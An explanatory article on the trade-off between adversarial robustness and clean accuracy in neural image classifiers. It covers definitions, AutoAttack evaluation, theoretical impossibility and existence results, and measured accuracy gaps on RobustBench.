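# Robustness and accuracy in neural classifiers: when one costs the other and when both improve

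## What accuracy and robustness mean and how each is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. A spam filter has two classes, while a program that names the animal in a photograph may have hundreds. A neural classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training on labelled examples. The network computes one score per class for each input and picks the class with the highest score. If a cat photo yields 5.2 for cat, 3.1 for dog and 0.4 for horse, the answer is cat, and it would still be cat if the dog score rose to 5.1.

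Neural networks that classify animal photos do very well on photos that resemble their training data. They can still fail when someone tampers with a photo, when the photos come from a different kind of camera, or when a photo shows no animal. Researchers have argued since at least 2018 about whether fixing these failures must make a classifier less accurate on ordinary photos. The answer depends on which failure they mean and how strictly they mean "must".

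Accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs, from the same distribution as the training data, that a classifier labels correctly. Many papers call it clean accuracy. An accuracy figure means little without the name of the dataset. CIFAR-10 holds small colour images in ten classes, CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, and ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photos in a thousand classes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took the best standard models, meaning those trained without any step aimed at robustness, from public leaderboards. The highest accuracy was 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, so a score of 92% would be mediocre on CIFAR-10 but a record on ImageNet.

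The photo or sentence has to be converted into numbers before this arithmetic can start. The input representation is the form in which an input reaches the network, such as pixels, discrete image codes or bytes. For text, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into units called tokens, which are often words or pieces of words.

### Three kinds of robustness

Suppose the animal classifier receives three new inputs: an altered photo of a cat, a pencil sketch of a cat, and a photo of a truck. Somebody has changed every pixel of the cat photo by an amount too small to notice, choosing the changes so that the dog score exceeds the cat score. The right answer for both the altered photo and the sketch is "cat". No label on the list fits the truck, so the best the system can do is flag it.

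The doctored photo tests robustness to worst-case small changes, where an opponent searches for the most damaging change. The sketch tests robustness to natural change, where there is no opponent and the classes stay the same, but their appearance or source differs. Researchers measure this by shifted accuracy, the share of changed inputs that the classifier gets right. The truck tests out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the flagging of inputs that belong to none of the classes.

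A classifier that is good at telling animals apart may still not detect on its own that a truck is not one of them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Training on cats and dogs rewards a network only for features that separate cats from dogs, so an airplane that has some of those features can receive a confident label. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the average probability of its top class was 91%.

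*A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, found that subfields use "robustness" and related terms in different ways. "OOD robustness" is especially easy to misread. It usually means accuracy on unusual inputs from known classes, such as a sketch, but sounds as if it meant detecting inputs from unknown classes, such as a truck shown to a model with no truck class. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) takes up a proposal to treat robustness as a relation that specifies what has to stay stable, under which changes, in what domain and within what tolerance. On that view, "this model is robust" is incomplete without those details.

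In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) scored 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities, with separate scores for robustness to adversarial attacks, to corruptions such as JPEG compression, and to changes of domain such as sketches. A larger training set improved nearly all of the qualities but lowered the adversarial robustness of Transformers, one of the two main families of network in the study. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tested existing methods on several natural changes, including image style, blur, geographic location and camera operation. Some methods consistently helped with changes in texture and local image statistics but not with changes of geography, and no method helped with every type of change.

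Hesse and colleagues divide each robustness score by the model's ordinary accuracy, which can make a model look more robust even if it makes more errors on shifted data. In a hypothetical case, a standard model gets 80% of photos and 40% of sketches right, and a modified one gets 70% and 37%. The modified model has the higher ratio (0.53 against 0.50) but mislabels more sketches. Accuracy on shifted data alone has the opposite weakness, since it tends to rise with ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is one attempt to correct for this. It measures how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts.

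People also disagree about whether an altered image of a known class can count as out-of-distribution. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detection, hold that a classifier should still call a blurry dog a dog, and they reserve "out-of-distribution" for cases like a car shown to an animal classifier. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) objects that some altered images of known classes are too damaged to classify, so the safe response is to reject them. That seems right for a medical scan with an artefact across the organ of interest, but it makes the correct answer depend on how bad the damage is, and there is no agreed threshold. The narrower definition in *OpenOOD v1.5* at least keeps the two measurements separate, because inputs of known classes count towards accuracy and only inputs of no known class count as out-of-distribution.

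### Adversarial accuracy and AutoAttack

To measure robustness, researchers first limit how much an attacker may change an image. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and the size of a change is measured with a rule called a norm. The most common is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the main public leaderboard for this kind of robustness, uses ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value move by at most 8 of its 255 steps. The leaderboard also has a track that uses the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, with ε = 0.5.

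Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the worst change within the budget. An input x with true class y counts as correct only if the classifier gives y the highest score on x + δ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Adversarial accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, because δ = 0 is one of the allowed changes.

The budget excludes many changes that would not fool a person. Rotating the cat photo by a few degrees, for example, changes many pixels by far more than 8 steps. Croce and colleagues therefore describe robustness to small bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient.

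Nobody can try every δ, and computing adversarial accuracy exactly is intractable in general, even for very small networks under the usual norms. Researchers instead run an attack, which is a search procedure for harmful changes. The standard one, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at or near the original photo and works out which way to move each pixel to increase the classifier's error. It takes a step in that direction, pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed out, and repeats. If the search succeeds, the input is vulnerable. If it fails, either the classifier is robust at that input or the attack was not good enough, and the failure doesn't show which. Adversarial accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

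Poorly tuned attacks were a serious problem for the field, and AutoAttack is the standard remedy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it from four attacks with fixed settings, so nobody has to tune them for each new defence. Two are improved versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and optimize different objectives. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random using only the class scores. An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

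AutoAttack uses several attacks because some defences disable one attack without making the classifier any safer. For instance, when the probability of the correct class is extremely close to 1, the gradient that PGD follows can round to zero, which stops the search. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 model classified 89.5% of its test images correctly under one of the two PGD variants and 0% under the other. Its designers had reported 31.4%. Across 49 deterministic models from recent papers, AutoAttack gave a lower figure than originally reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

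Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. It remains the usual test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench. The RobustBench leaderboard excludes some designs that AutoAttack cannot reliably evaluate, such as randomised classifiers and classifiers with zero gradients, which a model can have if it first rounds its inputs to a few discrete levels. High accuracy under AutoAttack is weak evidence that such a model is robust until someone has also tested it with an attack designed specifically for it.

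### AUROC and FPR95

A detector for unfamiliar inputs gives each input a score, which here is higher for more familiar inputs, and accepts those that score above a threshold. Users choose the threshold, so researchers usually evaluate detectors with a measure that does not depend on it, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). As Hendrycks and Gimpel explain, AUROC is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. It is 50% for a detector that guesses at random and 100% for a perfect one.

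Suppose four photos of familiar animals score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four photos of unfamiliar things, such as trucks, score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each familiar photo with each unfamiliar one gives 16 pairs. The photos at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all four unfamiliar ones, the photo at 0.6 scores higher than three, and the photo at 0.4 scores higher than two. That puts 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13 of the 16 pairs in the right order, or about 81%.

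FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better. With only four familiar photos, accepting at least 95% means accepting all four, so the threshold is 0.4. The trucks at 0.7 and 0.5 are also accepted. That is half of the unfamiliar inputs, so FPR95 is 50% even though the detector's AUROC is respectable.

Papers differ on which inputs they treat as "positive" when computing FPR95. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) both use the definition just given. Zhang and colleagues treat unfamiliar inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. Both definitions give 50% for these eight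 scores, but their results generally differ. AUROC is the same whichever group is treated as positive.

Both figures describe a classifier paired with a detector, and neither depends on whether the classifier can tell a cat from a dog. The same network can score well with one detector and poorly with another, which is why Hesse and colleagues left detection out of their comparison.

### Two claims called "a trade-off"

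Writers who say that robustness trades off against accuracy may mean that training a network to resist attacks with a particular method made it mislabel more ordinary photos. That claim depends on a baseline, which can be hard to find. Bunzel complains that papers on robustness almost always omit it. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in his collection has 93.6% accuracy and 75.28% adversarial accuracy, while the best standard model has 99.5% accuracy.

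The stronger claim is that no classifier attainable by any method is best on both measures. An attainable classifier is on the frontier, which economists call the Pareto frontier, if every other attainable classifier that is better on one measure is worse on the other. Here are four invented models.

| Model | Accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A (standard) | 96% | 0% |
| B | 91% | 60% |
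| C | 86% | 68% |
| D | 84% | 50% |

Models A, B and C are on the frontier. Model D is not, because B and C both beat it on accuracy and adversarial accuracy. Suppose the team behind B compares it only with D and reports gains of 7 points in accuracy and 10 points in adversarial accuracy. This is a legitimate joint improvement, a change that raises both accuracy and a stated robustness measure over a stated baseline. But A is still the most accurate model and C the most robust, and this would remain true even if a new model with 93% accuracy and 65% adversarial accuracy displaced B from the frontier. Ending the trade-off among these models would require a single classifier with at least 96% accuracy and at least 68% adversarial accuracy.

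The same pattern appears in published results. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compares ordinary adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, with a variant called PAT. On each of two datasets, at least one PAT model beat the whole frontier of ordinary adversarial training on both accuracy and adversarial accuracy. Within each method, though, there was still a trade-off between the two.

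A measured frontier describes only the classifiers that were tested. *Closing the Gap* (2023) traces a frontier by varying the setting of a defence against a fixed attack, and *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness* (2019) draws a separate curve for each network architecture. Neither procedure can rule out a better classifier that nobody has built, so showing that none is possible takes a proof or some other argument about all classifiers. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves a limit for one artificial data distribution, on which any classifier with at least 99% accuracy has at most 19% adversarial accuracy.

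Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, accept that current training methods for robustness lower accuracy but deny that the loss is inherent. In the four image datasets they measured, images of different classes lie 3 to 7 times the usual perturbation budget apart. They prove that a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists when classes are separated in this way. The theorem does not establish that anyone can train such a classifier from a finite set of images, and much of the dispute is over whether "attainable" means that the classifier exists or that it can be trained.

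## Why small worst-case changes to the input can set robustness against accuracy

The usual way to make a network resist small worst-case changes is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

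min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for its correct class, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. The algorithm alternates between them. It first attacks a batch of training photos with PGD, starting from a random change within the budget. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered photos, keeping the original labels, and moves on to the next batch.

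On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, so each weight update needed seven extra gradient computations.

The worst change to the input shifts when the weights change, so a weight update might not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the direction that lowers the loss at the worst input also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks have kinks that break the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but the loss on attacked photos still fell steadily in the experiments. The search also seems reliable, because when Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around the same photo, the final losses were all close together.

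The method works, but the resulting network labelled 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. This lower accuracy may seem surprising, because training on altered copies of photos is a standard way to raise accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training did raise accuracy when training examples were scarce, mostly on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With more examples, the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than standard ones.

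### A task on which no classifier can have both

To explain the loss, Tsipras and colleagues invented a task with two equally likely classes, +1 and −1. Each input has d + 1 numerical features. The first feature equals the correct class with probability p and the opposite class otherwise. Each of the other d features comes from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on η for class +1 and −η for class −1, where η is tiny.

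With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its centre is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier that predicts this sign is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the first feature, which is right 95% of the time.

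Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η, or 0.06. For an input of class +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature, which centres them on −0.03. They then have the same distribution as the weak features of class −1, and the averaging classifier is correct about 0.1% of the time. The first feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

The theorem covers every classifier on this task, however complex. A classifier with accuracy of at least 1 − δ has adversarial accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) for any budget of 2η or more. With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, this limit is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05, or 19%.

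The bound follows from counting inputs. Among 1,000 unaltered inputs, the first feature is wrong on about 50, and on those the weak features point to the right class. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 10 mistakes, so it can follow the first feature on at most 10 of the 50, or one in five. After the attacker flips the weak features on all 1,000 inputs, the first feature is right and the weak features point the wrong way on 950 of them. The classifier can't distinguish these from the original 50, so it again follows the first feature at most one time in five and gets at most 190 right. Making its 10 mistakes on other unaltered inputs instead would get fewer of the altered inputs right.

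A classifier that uses only the first feature scores 95% on both measures, which meets the bound exactly. Above 95%, each extra point of accuracy lowers the highest possible adversarial accuracy by at least 19 points. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for one common type of linear classifier, ordinary training on this task gives over 99% accuracy and under 1% adversarial accuracy, while adversarial training gives p on both. Adversarial training makes the classifier stop using features that are informative but easy to manipulate. More data would not remove the trade-off, because the bound follows from the distribution itself.

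The conflict on this task arises only if the attacker can make typical members of one class look like typical members of the other. If the attacker could move each feature by only η/3, the averaging classifier would still be right 97.7% of the time under attack.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two parts. Robust error is 100% minus adversarial accuracy, and natural error is 100% minus ordinary accuracy. The difference between them is the boundary error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes:

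robust error = natural error + boundary error

For instance, a model with 91% accuracy and 60% adversarial accuracy has a robust error of 40%, made up of 9 percentage points of natural error and 31 of boundary error.

This equation holds for every classifier and does not imply a conflict, since both parts could be zero. Robustness and accuracy conflict only if moving the boundary away from the data makes the classifier less accurate. For example, Zhang and colleagues divided the line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary and is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker. It therefore has lower robust error than the classifier that follows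 the stripes, but higher natural error.

In that example, a point that moves into the next stripe belongs to the other class, so the classifier that follows the stripes labels it correctly. This counts as an error only because it is scored against the point's original label. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, calls changes that alter the true class "relevant" and the rest "irrelevant", and warns that mixing up definitions of robustness has led to claims that only seem to contradict each other. The budgets used on photographs are meant to allow only irrelevant changes, such as altering a cat photo by 8 steps per colour value, which leaves it a photo of a cat.

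Zhang and colleagues turned the decomposition into a training method, TRADES. Let f(x) be a score whose sign gives the predicted class, and let φ be a penalty that shrinks as its argument grows, such as log₂(1 + e⁻ᵗ). TRADES looks for the f that minimises

E[ φ(f(x)·y) + max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ]

The first term is small when the score has the correct sign. The second is small when the score keeps the same sign everywhere within the budget, even if that sign is wrong. The number λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. On the striped line, a very large λ leads to the classifier that follows the stripes, and a λ close to zero leads to the one that always gives the same answer.

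Many later papers drop λ and multiply the second term by a weight β, so a larger β favours robustness. How much accuracy is lost for a given gain in robustness depends on the data. When Yang and colleagues raised β from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10, adversarial accuracy rose by 4.9 points and accuracy fell by 0.5 points. On Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with its classes merged into nine, the same change raised adversarial accuracy by 2.2 points and lowered accuracy by 3.4 points.

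### How far apart the classes lie

Both constructions depend on an attacker who can move an input into a region occupied by another class. Yang and colleagues tested whether this is possible in four image datasets by finding, for every training image, the nearest training image with a different label. They measured distances in the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. These distances should be halved before comparing them with ε, because a boundary halfway between two images is robust only if the attacker cannot move either image as far as the boundary.

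| Dataset | Budget ε | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance, as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

Yang and colleagues summarise the full distances as 3 to 7 times the budget, which fits the first three datasets. The ratio for Restricted ImageNet is 36, mostly because its budget is so small. Test images were slightly further still from training images of other classes.

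These figures leave out a few bad examples. SVHN contains one image that appears twice, labelled 1 in one copy and 5 in the other, plus a very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet has three duplicated images with conflicting labels and two noisy ones. No classifier can label both copies of a duplicated image correctly when their labels conflict, but a few cases among tens of thousands cannot explain a loss of several points of accuracy. *OCCAM* (2024) reports a similar check on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, where images of different classes were typically a non-zero distance apart under several norms. This finding is weaker because a non-zero distance can still be smaller than the perturbation budget.

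This separation guarantees that a robust and accurate classifier exists. Suppose any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, and let the classifier assign each input to the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves a cat photo by less than r, it is still less than r from the original photo and more than r from any input of another class, so the classifier still answers "cat". The classifier is therefore perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r.

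However, this classifier measures the distance to every possible image of each class, including images nobody has ever taken. Comparing a new photo with the nearest image in a finite training set is a different method, which the theorem doesn't cover. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements show only that pairs of images that lie close together but belong to different classes are too rare to appear in the test sets, and don't establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution.

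The separation is also a fairly weak property. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 means at least one of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image differs by 54 steps out of 255, which is true of almost any two photographs. Yang and colleagues showed that the smallest distance between classes shrinks when they assign the labels at random, so class structure plays some part. But knowing that images of cats and dogs are far apart in this sense isn't enough to label a new photo.

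The measurements do undermine the use of the artificial task as a model of photographs. The bell curves of Tsipras and colleagues have endless tails, so their two classes overlap, and the theorem requires a budget at least as large as the distance between the two class centres on each weak feature. In the image datasets, the usual budget is well below half the distance between classes. In defence of the original argument, trained networks may still get their accuracy from fragile features even when a robust alternative exists, as Tsipras and colleagues note. But that would depend on the networks and how people train them, so it could change.

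### Classifiers that are too simple

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, suggests that robust classification may need a more complex classifier than ordinary classification does. This could explain why training does not find a robust and accurate classifier even if one exists. His first example resembles the task above. Each of n features equals the correct class, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and the opposite class with probability 0.49. With 100,000 features, the total favors the correct class by about 2,000 on average, so a linear classifier that adds up the features is almost always right. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can shift the total by 50,000, which is more than enough to reverse its sign.

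Every linear classifier on this task is vulnerable, and among those that simply add up a chosen subset of the features, Nakkiran proves a trade-off:

adversarial error + (ordinary error)^γ ≥ 1

for some constant γ that does not depend on n. Using more features makes such a classifier more accurate and also easier to attack. Yet the conflict disappears if the classifier first rounds every feature to +1 or −1. A feature that the attacker has moved from 1 to 0.5 rounds back to 1, so the attack has no effect. This remedy fails on the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where the weak features can take any value and a shifted one looks no different from a genuine one.

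Rounding adds little to a linear classifier, but Nakkiran's second example shows that the gap in complexity between standard and robust classifiers can be much larger. Each input contains a string of bits z, and the correct class is g(z), where g is a function that takes exponential time to compute. The input also contains a number equal to ε when the class is 1 and 0 otherwise. A standard classifier can use that number to classify every input correctly. An attacker with budget ε can change the number so that it no longer reveals the class, so a robust classifier has to compute g.

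Experiments give mixed evidence on whether image networks are too simple in this sense. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks sometimes gave every image the same label after adversarial training, though ordinary training of the same networks worked. Wider networks did better on attacked images. Yang and colleagues trained networks of standard design on data that included the test images, and reached 100% accuracy and 99.99% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10. Because the networks had trained on the test images, these scores don't measure performance on new ones, but they do show that a network of ordinary size can be both accurate and robust on almost all of those images. The networks may have memorised them, so a rule that also works on new photos might still need a larger network.

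Nakkiran starts by assuming that robust image classifiers exist, since people classify images robustly. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore. Human vision therefore shows only that a classifier can be robust and as accurate as a person, not that a robust classifier can match the best standard model, which scores 99.5% on CIFAR-10.

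### Too little data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) offer another explanation in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. They show that when data are limited, robust training can lower accuracy even if a perfectly accurate and robust rule exists and the model can represent it.

For a simple example, suppose the true rule is y = x₁, and a linear model with three weights learns from one example, the input (0, 0, 1) with y = 0. Infinitely many sets of weights fit, and a common choice is the smallest, (0, 0, 0). Now add a second correct example, (1, 1, 0) with y = 1. The smallest weights that fit both are (½, ½, 0). The first weight is closer to its true value of 1, but the second, which should be 0, is now wrong. If x₂ has a variance of 10 in the test data and x₁ has a variance of 1, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. The correct example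 made the model worse because two examples can't determine three weights, and choosing the smallest weights that fit put some weight on x₂, which has no effect on y. Enough varied examples to determine all three weights would remove the harm.

Adversarial training likewise adds correctly labeled examples, the altered photos. Raghunathan and colleagues found that its accuracy penalty on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew, which they take to suggest that the penalty would disappear with unlimited data. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding of Tsipras and colleagues that adversarial training helps accuracy when data are scarce and hurts it when they are plentiful. The two findings could be compatible. Raghunathan and colleagues mention an analysis by Min and colleagues in which, for weak attackers, the penalty first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero. But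 the CIFAR-10 results stop at 50,000 images, so we can't tell from them whether the penalty would ever reach zero.

There is better evidence that trained networks are less robust on new images than on their training images. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 44% of attacked test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce memorisation, improved both accuracy and robustness. On SVHN, it raised one TRADES network's accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%, and its accuracy under a fairly weak ten-step attack from 54.4% to 62.4%.

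If lack of data is the problem, more data should help even without labels. Robust self-training tests this by training a standard network on the labelled photos, using that network to label a large pool of unlabelled ones, and then running adversarial training on all of them. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this method removes the conflict in linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data. In that setting, the robust model's ordinary error is no higher than the standard model's, and attacks do not increase that error.

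Adding 500,000 unlabelled images to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and adversarial accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. A standard network given the same images improved from 95.2% to 96.4%, so the accuracy gap between the two networks fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. This supports finite data as a partial explanation, but more than half of the gap remains unexplained.

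Even with enough data and a flexible enough model, training may not find a robust classifier. Nakkiran cites work by Bubeck and colleagues on a task where a robust classifier exists and a moderate number of examples is enough to determine it, but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find it. The task is artificial, and nobody has shown that classifying photographs is hard in the same way.

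### How far a robust boundary moves

The constructions above show that robustness and accuracy can conflict. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved a limit on how much robustness can reduce accuracy when the classifier may take any shape.

Morris and colleagues compare two ways of dividing the input space between two classes. The Bayes classifier assigns each point to whichever class is more likely there, which gives the highest possible accuracy. The adversarial classifier has the lowest possible robust error at budget ε. They measure the distance between the two classifiers by the Hausdorff distance, which is roughly the furthest that any point in one classifier's region for a class lies from the other classifier's region for the same class. They prove that within any bounded part of the space this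 distance is at most a constant times √ε, provided the Bayes boundary is not too jagged. If the boundary is also smooth, the bound is a constant times ε.

The difference comes from corners in the boundary. An attacker can exploit every stretch of boundary, so robust training acts like a penalty of about ε per unit of boundary length, which favors cutting corners off. Cutting a corner back by a distance r reduces the penalty by an amount of order εr, but it also mislabels a small area near the tip, which adds an amount of order r³ to the loss. The two balance when r² is about ε, so r is about √ε. A smooth boundary has no corners, so it moves only by about ε.

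An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values and ε = 0.031, that expression is 0.999, which is no restriction when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The new powers of ε don't depend on d, but the constants still do. In the smooth case, the constant typically grows in proportion to d. Since d × ε is about 96 for CIFAR-10, the new limit is informative for such images only if the remaining factor is very small.

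The theorem also limits the distance between the boundaries, not the loss of accuracy. The number of extra errors the robust classifier makes depends on how many inputs lie in the strip between the two boundaries and how strongly one class outnumbers the other there. Moving the boundary across a nearly empty strip barely changes accuracy, but even a small move could lower it a lot if the strip contains much of the data.

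The theorem of Morris and colleagues is consistent with the impossibility result of Tsipras and colleagues because the two apply to different kinds of data. The theorem assumes that the data have a continuous density that is positive everywhere, and that one class becomes steadily more likely than the other as one moves away from the boundary. The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues breaks the first condition because its first feature takes only two values. The theorem's constants also depend on the distribution, so it is most informative when ε is small compared with the scale on which the classes differ. In the artificial task, ε is twice that scale. Requiring a positive density everywhere also rules out the data studied by Yang and colleagues, whose positive result applies to classes with a gap between them rather than classes that meet.

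Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets. Their proof requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, with C between 3/2 and 3, so the requirement grows exponentially with the number of input values, d. At ε = 8/255, ten input values would already require more than 10²² examples, ignoring constants. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the proof would require about 10 to the power of 6,900 examples, while the dataset has 50,000 training images. Real images might need far fewer because they have so much structure, but the theorem doesn't use that structure, so it doesn't show how many would be enough.

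Accuracy and adversarial accuracy thus provably conflict for some distributions, such as the one with many weak features, and for some restricted families of classifiers, such as linear ones. Nobody has proved that they conflict for natural images at the usual budgets, and the measured distances between classes count against the simplest reason to expect it. But the positive results show only that accurate, robust classifiers exist, or that training would find them with impossible amounts of data. They leave open whether anyone can train a robust image classifier without losing accuracy.

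## How much accuracy adversarial training costs

Bunzel measured how much adversarial training has reduced accuracy in practice, using 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, all published between 2018 and 2024. He compared each model's accuracy with that of several standard models, including the best one on a public leaderboard, the median one, and one with the same architecture. For 94 models, nobody had published a standard accuracy for the exact architecture, so he used a related one.

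The table gives the mean gaps in percentage points. A negative number means that the robust models were less accurate.

| Benchmark | Robust models | Mean accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Gap to same or related architecture | Gap with exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
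| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |

The gap to the best standard model overstates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the best standard models tend to be larger and trained on far more data. The 91.0% record on ImageNet belongs to CoCa, a model trained on images with captions. When Bunzel excluded models that used extra data, the best accuracy on every dataset stayed the same, so the leaderboards' labels for extra data probably miss some cases.

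Comparing networks with the same architecture comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training. Among exact architecture matches on CIFAR-10, the mean gap at the usual ℓ∞ budget is 7.9 points, the same as Mądry and colleagues found in 2017. These gaps may be too small. For ImageNet, Bunzel took many of the standard accuracies from the original weights in the software library torchvision, which also offers weights from improved training recipes. Only 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 models have exact matches, so the smaller gap there may partly reflect which models those are.

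Robust models have also become much more accurate over these years, which the overall averages don't show. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, the ten most robust models are on average 5.9 points less accurate than the best standard model, compared with 12.0 points for all 98. More robust models are often more accurate too, mostly because later teams used more data and larger networks, which improve both robustness and accuracy. The mean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024.

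### The record on CIFAR-10

Bunzel's most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% accuracy and 75.28% adversarial accuracy under AutoAttack. It uses MeanSparse, an operation added after adversarial training to suppress small variations in the network's internal values. An attack adapted to this model lowers its adversarial accuracy to 73.10%, according to RobustBench. The adapted attack replaces MeanSparse with a smoother approximation when it computes gradients.

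The underlying network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024). Without MeanSparse it has 93.68% accuracy and 73.71% adversarial accuracy, so MeanSparse seems to have lowered both slightly. MeanSparse models also had the highest adversarial accuracy on Bunzel's other three benchmarks, but the strongest known attacks listed by Croce and colleagues lower those figures by 2.5 to 3.2 points. None of the four MeanSparse models still ranks first. This doesn't affect the accuracy gaps, but it means Bunzel's most robust models are less robust than they appear.

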